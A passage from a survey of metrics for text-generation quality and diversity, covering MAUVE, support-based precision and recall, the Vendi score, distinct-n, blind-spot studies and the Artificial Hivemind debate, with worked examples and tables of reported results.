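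In an invented example, texts are points on a line, and each has a ball that reaches to its nearest neighbour in the same set. The human texts are at 1, 2, 8 and 9, so their balls cover 0 to 3 and 7 to 10. The generated texts are at 1.5, 2.1, 2.5 and 5. Three of the four lie in a human ball, so precision is 0.75. The generated balls contain the human texts at 1 and 2 but miss those at 8 and 9, so recall is 0.5. The ball around the generated text at 5 runs from 2.5 to 7.5. If that text moves to 5.5, its ball covers 2.5 to 8.5 and recall rises to 0.75, although the model still writes nothing like the texts at 8 and 9. Le Bronnec and colleagues list this sensitivity to outliers among the limitations of their method.

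Precision and recall defined on supports also don't measure how often a model writes each kind of text. A model that wrote about the sea 97% of the time and about each of the other three topics 1% of the time would have a precision and a recall of 1 by definition, but its ideal classifier score would be only 0.28.

The researchers gave Llama 2, Mistral and other models the first ten words of web texts and compared the continuations with human ones. Their main finding was that chat models, which had gone through instruction tuning and in some cases preference tuning, had higher precision and lower recall than the pre-trained models they were built from. Larger models had higher recall. In a task of writing Wikipedia-style biographies, adding example biographies to the prompt raised the chat models' recall considerably, up to a plateau, so prompting could recover part of the lost diversity.

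When there is no human text to compare with, one model's text can serve as the reference for another's. On 50 creative-writing prompts, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83 relative to Llama 2 70B Chat. Nearly everything Mistral wrote resembled something from Llama, but some of Llama's texts were unlike any of Mistral's.

On the biographies, MAUVE correlated at 0.78 with precision and 0.32 with recall. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate the diversity of batches of ten texts, and its ratings correlated at 0.85 with recall and 0.44 with MAUVE. MAUVE's formula treats the two faults symmetrically, but on these systems the score mostly tracked quality. The study used no human raters, and GPT-3.5 gave chat models such uniformly high quality scores that the researchers left those models out of the quality correlations.

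### When quality and diversity add up to a distance

The plots of BLEU against Self-BLEU in earlier studies assume that a model with better quality and better diversity is closer to human text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation*, worked out when this is true. They number all possible texts and write Pᵢ for the probability of text i in human writing and Qᵢ for its probability under the generator. Their theorem covers scores of the form

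quality U = Σ Qᵢ f(Pᵢ) and diversity V = Σ g(Qᵢ).

The function f must be strictly increasing, so that writing more of what people often write raises quality. The function g must be strictly concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so that spreading probability more evenly raises diversity. The theorem adds a condition that ties the two functions together. There must be constants w ≤ 0 and b such that

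g(x) = w ∫₀ˣ f(u) du + bx.

If this holds, the weighted sum αU + (1 − α)V, with α = w/(w − 1), reaches its maximum only when Q equals P. The gap between that maximum and a generator's score is then a divergence, which is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise.

One pair that meets the condition is f(x) = log x with g(x) = −x log x. Quality is then the average log probability of the generated texts under the distribution of human text, diversity is the entropy of the generator, and the shortfall is half the KL divergence of Q from P. Another pair is f(x) = x with g(x) = −x², where w = −2, b = 0 and α = 2/3. The shortfall is then one third of the sum of the squared differences between Q and P.

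In the example with four topics, this sum is 0.25 for Model X and 0.31 for Model Y, so X is closer to human text by this measure. The KL divergence of the model from human text is 0.69 for X and infinite for Y, because Y produces garbage, which people never write. The KL divergence of human text from the model is infinite for X and 0.69 for Y. All three are valid divergences, and the choice among them determines how much diversity counts relative to quality.

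Without the tying condition, a generator can beat human text on both scores. Suppose people write three texts with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an evaluator uses f(x) = x for quality and entropy for diversity, which are each reasonable alone but do not match. Human text scores 0.460 on quality and 0.898 on diversity. A generator with probabilities 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 scores 0.461 and 0.904, so the evaluator would prefer it to a perfect copy of human writing. With the matching diversity function −x², the generator scores lower on diversity than human text, at −0.469 against −0.460.

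The same failure affects BLEU and Self-BLEU. Li and colleagues found that, for one-word texts, the pair meets the condition only with one reference and two generated texts. They then built a deliberately poor generator for real data. It usually copied a random sentence from the reference set, which gets a perfect BLEU, and otherwise wrote random words, which lower Self-BLEU because they share few n-grams with other texts. On news sentences with n-grams of up to four words, this generator's BLEU was 0.21 higher than that of real text at the same Self-BLEU, and on image captions it was 0.16 higher.

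These gaps are larger than many of the reported differences between systems. Li and colleagues advise against using the pair and propose the x and −x² scores on n-grams of two or three words. On the news data, the gap for the new scores was at most 0.1% of the whole range of quality for such n-grams, compared with 21% for BLEU on four-word n-grams. The theorem covers only generation without a prompt, and Li and colleagues expect that scores conditioned on a prompt, as in dialogue, need a separate analysis.

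### Why MAUVE agrees with readers

The symmetric area may have little to do with MAUVE's success. In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) compared the area with four older divergences, including ordinary KL in both directions. They calculated each measure both from the clusters and from word sequences, using simple n-gram models to estimate the probability of each text for the word-sequence version. They tested the measures on the eight GPT-2 settings and human judgements from the 2021 paper.

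Every divergence agreed better with readers' judgments when it used clusters. With clusters, two older divergences did slightly better than the area under the curve that MAUVE uses. The researchers concluded that MAUVE "was right for the wrong reasons". Clusters also poorly approximate the distribution over texts, which is what the theory describes. The probabilities that the clusters assigned to generated texts correlated negatively with those from the model that wrote them.

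The KL divergence between two distributions over texts equals the divergence between their cluster shares plus the divergence inside the clusters. MAUVE compares only the cluster shares, so differences between human and generated text that do not move texts from one cluster to another do not affect the score.

To find out what moves texts between clusters, Pimentel and colleagues compared 2,500 human-written articles with 2,500 others they had altered. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the divergences, and the altered texts still scored closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's output did. Cutting texts to a third of their length had a larger effect. Swapping the first halves of different texts also raised the divergences noticeably, and shuffling all the words raised them greatly.

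The clusters seem to reflect syntax and coherence more than surface detail. This may suit strong models, which rarely make grammatical mistakes. But it also lets developers game the score, since a system can keep its score while producing text that no reader would accept.

### Damaged texts with high scores

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged human text in a controlled way and checked whether the scores fell. For MAUVE, they used 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens as the reference set and another 1,000 as the texts to score. In each scored paragraph, they either shuffled ten consecutive tokens or replaced them with random ones.

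| Damage | MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings | MAUVE with RoBERTa embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Ten random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Ten random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| Ten random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Ten shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 |
| Ten shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 |
| Ten shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 |

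MAUVE uses the embedding of each text's final token. Its default model, GPT-2, bases that embedding mostly on the tokens just before the final one, so nonsense at the start of a paragraph hardly affects it. He and colleagues recommend replacing GPT-2 with RoBERTa or a similar model, because RoBERTa processes text in both directions and its embedding reflects the whole paragraph.

After the switch, the score responds to the damage, but the size of the drop doesn't reflect how severe it is. Ten tokens are about 4% of a paragraph, and a reader would probably still find most of it usable, yet the score drops almost to zero. This happens because every text has the same kind of damage, so nearly all the damaged paragraphs can fall into their own clusters. A low MAUVE shows that two sets of texts are easy to separate, not necessarily that one set is much worse.

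The study found faults in other model-based scores as well. GPT-2's perplexity was 25.6 on real Wikipedia text and 4.5 on random strings of ten very common 4-grams. GPT-2 models also gave lower (better) perplexity to text from models of their own size. GPT-2 Small gave a perplexity of 21.1 to text from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small and 24.4 to text from GPT-2 Large, while a larger outside model scored the GPT-2 Large text much better. UniEval, a trained scorer that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary, gave real summaries an average of 0.864, but it gave 0.905 to a text that only stated that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary.

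### Uses and problems in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use MAUVE mostly when the goal is to imitate a set of texts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data that protects the privacy of the people in the original data, describes MAUVE as widely adopted for synthetic text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses it to compare simulated users with real ones on Reddit and in two collections of chatbot conversations. Matching a distribution suits both uses better than it suits story writing, because a simulator that writes better than the users it imitates is less accurate.

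MAUVE scores still depend on the choice of embedding model. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) found that the embedding models used in earlier work on private synthetic data cut off every text after 75 to 256 tokens, so the scores covered only the openings of longer texts. Two weaker embedding models also gave the same synthetic dataset a higher MAUVE than a stronger one did. A likely reason is that a weak model places different texts close together, which puts human and generated texts in the same clusters.

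*SOL* (2026) calculated MAUVE for one diffusion language model on one dataset and found that the score changed with the number of texts and the number of clusters. With the usual ratio of one cluster per ten texts, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts.

The theory in the 2022 paper may explain this. For a related summary of the same divergence frontier, the error with n texts and k clusters is at most of the order of √(k/n) + k/n + 1/k. If k is always a tenth of n, the first two terms do not shrink as the evaluator collects more texts. To balance the errors, k should grow only with the cube root of n, so eight times as many texts would need twice as many clusters.

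The original paper reported that MAUVE was robust to the number of clusters, because rankings of systems hardly changed between k = 100 and k = 5,000. Both findings can hold, since rankings may stay the same while scores change. However, they mean that scores from different papers can't be compared. *ELF* (2026) reports a MAUVE of up to 0.831 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports 0.010 to 0.014 on the same collection.

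*ELF* compared about 5,120 generated texts with a million reference passages, used a newer embedding model, and reported the best score among several configurations. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* compared 5,000 generated texts with 5,000 reference texts. Some of the gap between their scores may reflect a real difference between the generators, but the scores alone are not enough to determine how much.

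MAUVE may also improve while substantial errors in the distribution remain, according to *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026). The paper tested diffusion models on artificial data from a random process whose exact distribution was known.

*SOL* proposes replacing MAUVE with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one set would have to move to match another. When the researchers replaced tokens at the start of texts with random ones, the new measure detected the damage and MAUVE did not.

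### Whether these scores fall when a text contradicts itself

In theory, single scores should penalize inconsistency. If one in five of a model's stories contains a contradiction that no human author would leave in, an ideal classifier would label all of those stories as machine-written, so the model's ideal score could not exceed 0.8. But this holds for a distance between whole distributions of texts, and practical scores use much less information.

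MAUVE can fail to detect contradictions within a text. A story in which Mara's key is brass in the first line and silver in the last can have the same subject, style and grammar as a consistent story. If both land in the same cluster, the contradiction doesn't affect the score, because MAUVE ignores differences within clusters. Precision has the same weakness, since the contradictory story will probably lie inside a ball around some human story. MAUVE's default embeddings make this worse, because a contradiction often depends on an early statement, and GPT-2's final token carries little information about the start of a text.

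Tests on damaged text partly support this. He and colleagues found that MAUVE, with either GPT-2 or RoBERTa embeddings, scored paragraphs with switched sentences no lower than intact ones. Pimentel and colleagues did find an effect when they joined halves of different articles, but that usually changes the subject halfway through, which is a much cruder fault than a key that changes from brass to silver.

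HUSE is the most likely to detect a contradiction, because people read every text. Someone who reads that a shop is closed on Saturday, and then a reply inviting the customer in on Saturday, may well rate the reply as untypical. But the raters judged typicality rather than consistency, and they read only single sentences with their context. A rater could catch a contradiction between two distant pages of a story only by remembering the first page while judging the second.

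## Which diversity metrics can be trusted

HUSE, MAUVE and recall all need human texts for comparison. Without human texts, an evaluator can still measure how much a model's texts differ from one another. Form-based metrics do this by comparing wording, and content-based metrics by comparing meaning, usually through embeddings. The two kinds can rank the same two sets of texts in opposite orders.

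### Distinct n-grams, pairwise distance and the Vendi score

The simplest form-based metric is the distinct n-gram ratio, or distinct-n, which is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. Suppose a model's three answers to a prompt are "time is a river", "time is a river" and "the bus was late". The set contains nine 2-grams, of which six are different, so distinct-2 is 6/9 = 0.67. For a single text, one minus this ratio is seq-rep-n, the repetition measure in Nguyen's thesis.

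Average pairwise distance is the most common content-based metric. For n texts with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, it is

(2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. If the bus text has a similarity of 0 to the river text, the three pairs have distances of 0, 1 and 1, and the average is 0.67.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took a third approach from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a population. The evaluator builds a table K of the similarity between every two texts, divides it by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result. These are numbers that add up to one and show, roughly, how much of the set belongs to each separate kind of text. The score is

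exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

For the three answers, K/3 is this table:

| | River | River | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| River | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The two identical texts give an eigenvalue of 2/3, the bus text gives 1/3, and the third eigenvalue is 0. The entropy is 0.270 + 0.366 = 0.637, so the Vendi score is exp(0.637) = 1.89. Three copies of one text would score 1, and three unrelated texts would score 3. The score here is a little under 2 because the set has two kinds of text but one is more common.

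We now replace the second answer with "the hours flow like a stream" and assume its embedding has a similarity of 0.9 to the river text and 0 to the bus text.

| Set | Distinct-2 | Average pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, river, bus | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| River, stream, bus | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.16 |

Distinct-2 rises to its maximum, although the model has only said the same thing in new words. The two embedding metrics rise slightly.

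The embedding metrics can also give conflicting results. The next table adds Chamfer distance, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour in the set.

| Set of four texts | Average pairwise distance | Chamfer distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated texts, each written twice | 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Four different texts, every similarity 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.26 |

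Average pairwise distance ranks the set with duplicates higher, because the large distances between the two groups outweigh the zero distances within them. Friedman and Dieng found a real case among programs that generate molecules, where average distance ranked one program among the most diverse and the Vendi score ranked it last. Its output contained groups of identical or nearly identical molecules.

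*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduced versions of the Vendi score with different orders. A low order gives more weight to rare kinds of text, and the score at infinite order depends only on the most common kind. The river, river and bus set scores 1.94 at order 0.5 and 1.5 at order infinity.

The choice of similarity function matters as much as the formula. When Friedman and Dieng scored image captions, they measured similarity by n-gram overlap, so the Vendi score reflected differences in wording. Five human captions of an image scored 4.88 on average, close to the maximum of 5. Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise gets a high score, so an evaluator has to measure quality separately.

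### Testing a metric against a known level of diversity

Researchers check quality metrics by comparing them with human ratings, but it was unclear whether people could rate diversity reliably. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) therefore proposed producing sets of texts whose diversity is known in advance and checking whether a metric's scores follow the known levels.

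In the first of two versions, a model wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, and a good metric had to rise with the temperature. In the second, crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. They then chose one of their responses and rephrased it five times, which gave a set with varied wording and a single meaning. The table shows rank correlations for one of the three tasks, which was to complete a three-word opening.

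| Metric | Temperature test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n, averaged over n = 1 to 5 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Human rating of the whole set | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n beat the human raters on the first test but did far worse than them on the second, the content test, where human raters beat every automatic metric in all three tasks. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mainly changes wording. If this also holds for current models, a temperature sweep may change what a model writes about less than a form-based metric suggests.

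Poor writing can lower human ratings of diversity. In a pilot, people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, so Tevet and Berant had workers rate the quality of one response first and then ignore quality when rating diversity. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos may have seen the same effect in 2026, when three people rated sets of five stories. Their method led a rival in diversity by 31% in the human ratings and by 10.5% on their automatic measure, and they suggest that the raters marked down the rival's poorer stories.

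### Twelve metrics on commonsense sentences

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, ran a larger comparison. (This Zhang did not write the study of the likelihood trap.) In their main task, a model receives three to five words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", and writes plausible sentences that use all of them. They tested seven form-based metrics (Self-BLEU with 3-grams and 4-grams, distinct-4, the entropy of 2-grams, and the Vendi score on n-grams at three orders) and five content-based metrics (average cosine distance, Chamfer distance, and the Vendi score on embeddings at the same three orders).

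Three models, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, wrote four sentences for each of 1,497 groups of words. From each of these ordinary sets, the researchers made three more high-quality sets by replacing some sentences with paraphrases of others. One set, for example, had a sentence, two paraphrases of it and one other sentence. They also made three kinds of low-quality set:

- grammatical sentences that make no sense
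- ordinary sentences with the nouns and pronouns shuffled
- ordinary sentences with all the words shuffled

GPT-4o then rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The researchers had first asked it to pick the more diverse of two sets, but it chose the second one 87% of the time, even after they had randomly swapped the order. They switched to separate ratings, averaged five per set, and dropped pairs whose averages differed by less than 0.5. A metric's accuracy is the share of the remaining pairs in which it ranks the two sets as GPT-4o did, so guessing would score 50%. Each pair contained two high-quality sets or two low-quality ones. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo's sentences:

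| Metric | All pairs | High-quality pairs | Low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, 3-grams | 48.4% | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Vendi score on n-grams, order 1 | 49.0% | 73.4% | 28.8% |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0% | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Entropy of 2-grams | 62.9% | 59.2% | 65.9% |
| Average cosine distance | 76.9% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Chamfer distance | 80.6% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| Vendi score on embeddings, order 0.5 | 80.7% | 80.2% | 81.1% |

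Over all pairs, the content-based metrics did better than the form-based ones with each of the three models. The advantage was smaller on a second task, describing how two concepts relate, where the best content-based metric reached 67.8% and the best form-based one 62.2%. On a third, explaining why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense, the best scores for the two types were nearly equal, at 77.4% and 77.3%. Even on the main task, the entropy of 2-grams, a form-based metric, was the most accurate of the twelve metrics on Llama's low-quality sets, at 74.4%, but it was no better than guessing on Llama's high-quality sets.

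How the embedding metrics compare depends on the kind of repetition. Chamfer distance fell from 20.1 for ordinary sets to 3.1 for a set of two sentences and a paraphrase of each, because every sentence had a near-duplicate. It was 9.5 for a set of one sentence, two paraphrases of it and an unrelated sentence. The Vendi score of order 1 ranked these two sets in the opposite order, with 1.60 for the first and 1.55 for the second. Vendi's order seems more sensible, since the first set expresses two ideas equally often and the second mostly repeats one.

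### What the metrics do with broken sentences

Embedding metrics reach 81% accuracy on low-quality pairs, but each of these pairs compares one bad set with another, so the result doesn't show that the metrics are safe to use on bad text. The average scores, again for GPT-4 Turbo, show what happens when an evaluator compares bad text with good text. Higher means more diverse in every row.

| Metric | Ordinary sentences | Grammatical nonsense | All words shuffled |
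|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, 3-grams, subtracted from 100 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 96.8 |
| Distinct-4 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 99.9 |
| Average cosine distance | 26.8 | 42.0 | 27.6 |
| Chamfer distance | 20.1 | 35.2 | 21.3 |
| Vendi score on embeddings, order 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.59 | 2.72 |

All five metrics score shuffled words above the sentences they came from. Form-based metrics overrate shuffled text the most, because shuffling breaks up the phrases that the sentences share. Shuffling barely changes the scores from embedding metrics, but two of these metrics score nonsense much higher than sensible sentences. A model could therefore raise its diversity score on either kind of metric by writing worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should evaluate diversity without considering quality.

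The averages also suggest why Self-BLEU fell so far below 50% on low-quality pairs. It rates shuffled words as more diverse than nonsense, while average cosine distance does the reverse. GPT-4o's rankings probably agreed with the embeddings, since nonsense sentences at least describe different events. If so, much of the gap between the two metric families on low-quality text comes from how they rank shuffled words against nonsense.

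### GPT-4o as the ground truth

Zhang and colleagues had five trained annotators check GPT-4o's preferences on 70 pairs, all of them high-quality. On average, an annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 80.6% of the pairs, and the annotators' agreement with one another was moderate, with a kappa of 0.45. The largest differences between form-based and content-based metrics appeared on low-quality text, where GPT-4o was the only judge. Its instructions already ruled out counting nonsense as diversity.

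The check also limits how finely the results can rank the best metrics, which agreed with GPT-4o about as often as people did. A metric that scored 85% might measure diversity better, or it might just share more of GPT-4o's biases. Removing pairs with similar ratings also made the test easier than ordinary use, where evaluators often compare two systems that are nearly equal.

Some of the evidence does not depend on GPT-4o. The researchers knew that each set of paraphrases was less varied than the ordinary set it came from, so this comparison resembles Tevet and Berant's content test. In a sample of 200 sets of each kind, the two groups' Self-BLEU scores overlapped heavily, while their Chamfer scores overlapped less. Together with the human-written sets from 2020, this is good evidence for preferring embeddings to n-grams when measuring whether a model's outputs contain more than one idea.

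### Larger sets and other embedding models

A set of four sentences can be too small to show how the embedding metrics differ. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them on sets of 10,000 items in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They split diversity into variety (the number of categories in a set), balance (how evenly the items are spread over the categories) and disparity (how different the categories are). For a set of stories, these would be the number of plots, whether one plot dominates, and how different the plots are.

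For each component, Su and colleagues built sequences of five sets in which only that component increased, and checked whether each metric's scores rose in the same order. One version used artificial points instead of texts, and the other used Wikipedia sentences grouped by topic. Six metrics were nearly perfect on the artificial points. On the Wikipedia sentences, none reached a correlation of 0.9 on all three components. Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a graph, had the highest average correlation, at 0.88. Chamfer distance averaged 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. The correlation for average pairwise distance fell to about half its value on the artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise against using this metric.

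The evidence from small sets doesn't fully support that advice, because average distance was only a few points behind there. Su and colleagues tested very large collections of single sentences, so their results may not apply to an evaluator with twenty stories per prompt. Their results also changed with the embedding model. Average distance measured variety and balance poorly with one model and reasonably well with another.

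Embedding models can also measure different things, so using only one kind can hide a difference in diversity. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With embeddings trained to capture meaning, the Vendi scores were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for the models. With embeddings trained to capture style, the scores were 3.3 for people and 1.57 for the models. The models' essays were nearly as varied in meaning as the people's, but much more uniform in style.

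### Infinity-Chat and the Artificial Hivemind

Embedding similarity is also the main evidence for the claim that chatbots give everyone the same answers, an effect Jiang and colleagues named the Artificial Hivemind. They sorted their collection of open-ended queries, Infinity-Chat, into six main categories and 17 subcategories, and a query could belong to several categories. Creative writing accounted for 58% of the queries and brainstorming for 15%. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 of the queries.

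Answers from different models were also similar, so users may not get much more variety by switching models. The average similarity between answers from two models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model from Alibaba were among the closest pairs, at 82%. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each query. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model had its own way of answering.

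Some of this repetition is verbatim. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". A word-overlap metric would detect that repetition, but not the similarity between the many metaphors that compare time to a river in different words.

### How much similarity is normal

Answers to unrelated queries are a weak baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, because answers to the same prompt share a topic, length and format whatever they say. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

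An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what different ideas would produce. The effect does not disappear, though, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the baseline pairs. Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so how this compares with people is unknown.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the metaphors about time. The two clusters in the original study appeared on a flat plot of the embeddings, but a similar plot from 15 newer models captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. They therefore had a language model label what each of their 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers. A sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%) were more common than the weaver (13.6%), and more than 30 other images appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers used several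 metaphors. Among the 617 answers that used only one, the effective number of images was 1.86, the exponential of the entropy of their shares. The Vendi score would give the same value if two answers had a similarity of 1 when they used the same image and 0 otherwise.

The labels contradict the description of two clusters but support the wider concern about sameness, since four in five answers use the same image. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because answers within each model varied less on it than on any of the other eleven topics.

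### What one similarity score leaves out

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested embedding similarity against human judgement on 90 pairs of Infinity-Chat answers. Three people rated how similar each pair was in meaning and, separately, in form. The rank correlations were:

| Measure of similarity | With ratings of meaning | With ratings of form |
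|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Embeddings matched sentence by sentence | 0.61 | not given |
| BLEU | 0.54 | not given |

Word overlap did better than whole-answer embeddings on meaning, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. Text length may explain the difference. An embedding of one sentence can represent most of what it says, but an embedding of a long answer mainly reflects its topic, which all answers to a prompt share. Two answers with a similarity of 0.85 differed in content and structure, and the raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. With 90 pairs, the exact order of the three measures is uncertain, but sentence-by-sentence matching is a sensible default for longer texts.

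Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 recent models using a score that corrects for the shared prompt:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

D_intra is the average distance between answers from the same model, D_inter the distance between answers from different models, and D_random the distance between randomly paired answers. N = (D_random − D_inter)/(D_random − D_intra), which is 1 if switching models adds no more variety than asking the same model again. With embeddings, D_intra was 0.101, D_inter 0.176 and D_random 0.895, so N = 0.719/0.794 = 0.91. With BLEU, N was 0.34. Different models therefore say similar things in noticeably different words.

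Different metrics can show opposite trends over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) asked models from several developers for unusual uses of objects, and found that the average embedding distance between developers' models fell from about 0.50 for the earliest releases to below 0.40 for the latest. Qiu and colleagues found a similar 10% fall between 2024 and 2026 on Infinity-Chat queries. But the distance between models rose by 9.6% when they measured it by matching sentences, and the distance between the models' wordings also rose slightly. Most measures in the same study showed each model's own answers becoming more alike over that period.

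### Twenty-five opinions on each answer

Similar answers would be a smaller problem if everyone wanted the same one. To test whether people do, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements on each item, where earlier datasets typically had about three. For each of 50 queries, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers, for a total of 31,250 judgements.

People often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. An average score hides this disagreement. If 25 people all rate an answer 3, the average is 3.0. If 12 people rate it 1 and 13 rate it 5, the average is 3.08, although nobody thinks the answer is mediocre.

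Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with perplexity-based scores from 56 language models and scores from six reward models and four model judges. Agreement was clearly lower on answers of similar quality, and also lower on the answers that divided people most. Part of the first drop is expected, because chance determines much of the order of answers with nearly equal average ratings, so even a perfect judge would correlate less. The second drop is harder to dismiss. A system that keeps only the answers a judge scores highest may discard some that a large minority of readers would have preferred.

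## Counting diversity only among good outputs

Random or shuffled words can score as highly diverse, so an evaluator may discard poor outputs before measuring diversity. Filtering matters most in the debate over whether preference tuning makes models less varied, because it can reverse the answer.

### Ten outputs from each of two models

Suppose a base model, trained only to predict text, and a preference-tuned version of it each write ten continuations of "Mara found a brass key under the kitchen floor". In this invented example, each letter stands for a plot and each number is a quality score out of 10.

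| Model | Continuations |
|---|---|
| Base | A9, B8, C6, D4, E4, F3, G3, H2, I2, J1 |
| Tuned | A8, A7, A7, A7, B7, B7, C7, D6, E6, F2 |

Most of the base model's weaker texts drift off topic or become incoherent. Each fails in a different way, so a diversity metric counts each one as different. The next table uses a quality threshold of 6.

| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Different plots among all ten | 10 | 6 |
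| Continuations that reach the threshold | 3 | 9 |
| Different plots among those | 3 | 5 |
| Share of pairs among those with different plots | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The base model is more diverse without the filter, but with it, ten continuations from the tuned model contain five usable plots and ten from the base model contain three. The tuned model still repeats plots more often. Of the 36 pairs among its nine good continuations, 7 share a plot, while no two of the base model's good continuations do.

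### The 2023 finding that preference tuning reduces diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured diversity without a quality filter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

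The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. RLHF greatly reduced diversity as measured by a length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams and by the average distance between embeddings. A third metric, which checks whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. The first two metrics dropped much less when the researchers compared summaries of different posts.

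RLHF training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its supervised version. Kirk and colleagues increased this penalty to try to recover the diversity lost in RLHF, but diversity fell further. On general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in diversity between the supervised and RLHF models, and suspected that their metrics did not suit longer answers.

GPT-4, as the judge, rated the RLHF summaries higher than the supervised ones. Some of the diversity may therefore have been lost because the model stopped writing bad summaries, but the metrics could not distinguish this from a loss of good ones.

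### Effective semantic diversity

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed a measure that can. Effective semantic diversity is

(number of different meanings among the valid outputs) / (number of all outputs).

In the Mara example, it is 3/10 for the base model and 5/10 for the tuned one.

The researchers had models write computer programs, whose validity and meaning can be checked without human raters. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the task, leaving only a description of the input, such as a list of groups of four real numbers. A model could write any function that accepts this input. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on every test input, however different their code looks.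 The tests may miss rare cases where two programs differ, making the measured diversity slightly too low.

Validity is a weak requirement here, because a function that ignores its input and always returns zero would pass. The measure therefore counts how many different working programs a model writes, whether or not they are useful.

The formula also depends on the number of outputs. A model that can write only three kinds of program scores 3/10 with ten samples and 3/100 with a hundred. This does not matter when every model writes the same number of outputs, but it distorts a comparison of valid programs alone, because some models write more valid programs than others. For that comparison, Shypula and colleagues used the share of pairs with different meanings, as in the last row of the Mara table.

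Stories have no test inputs, so GPT-4.1 mini judged both the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, on scales from 0 to 1. The effective distance between stories a and b is

quality(a) × quality(b) × (1 − similarity(a, b)).

This formula has no threshold. A weak story still counts, but for less.

### What tuning did to programs

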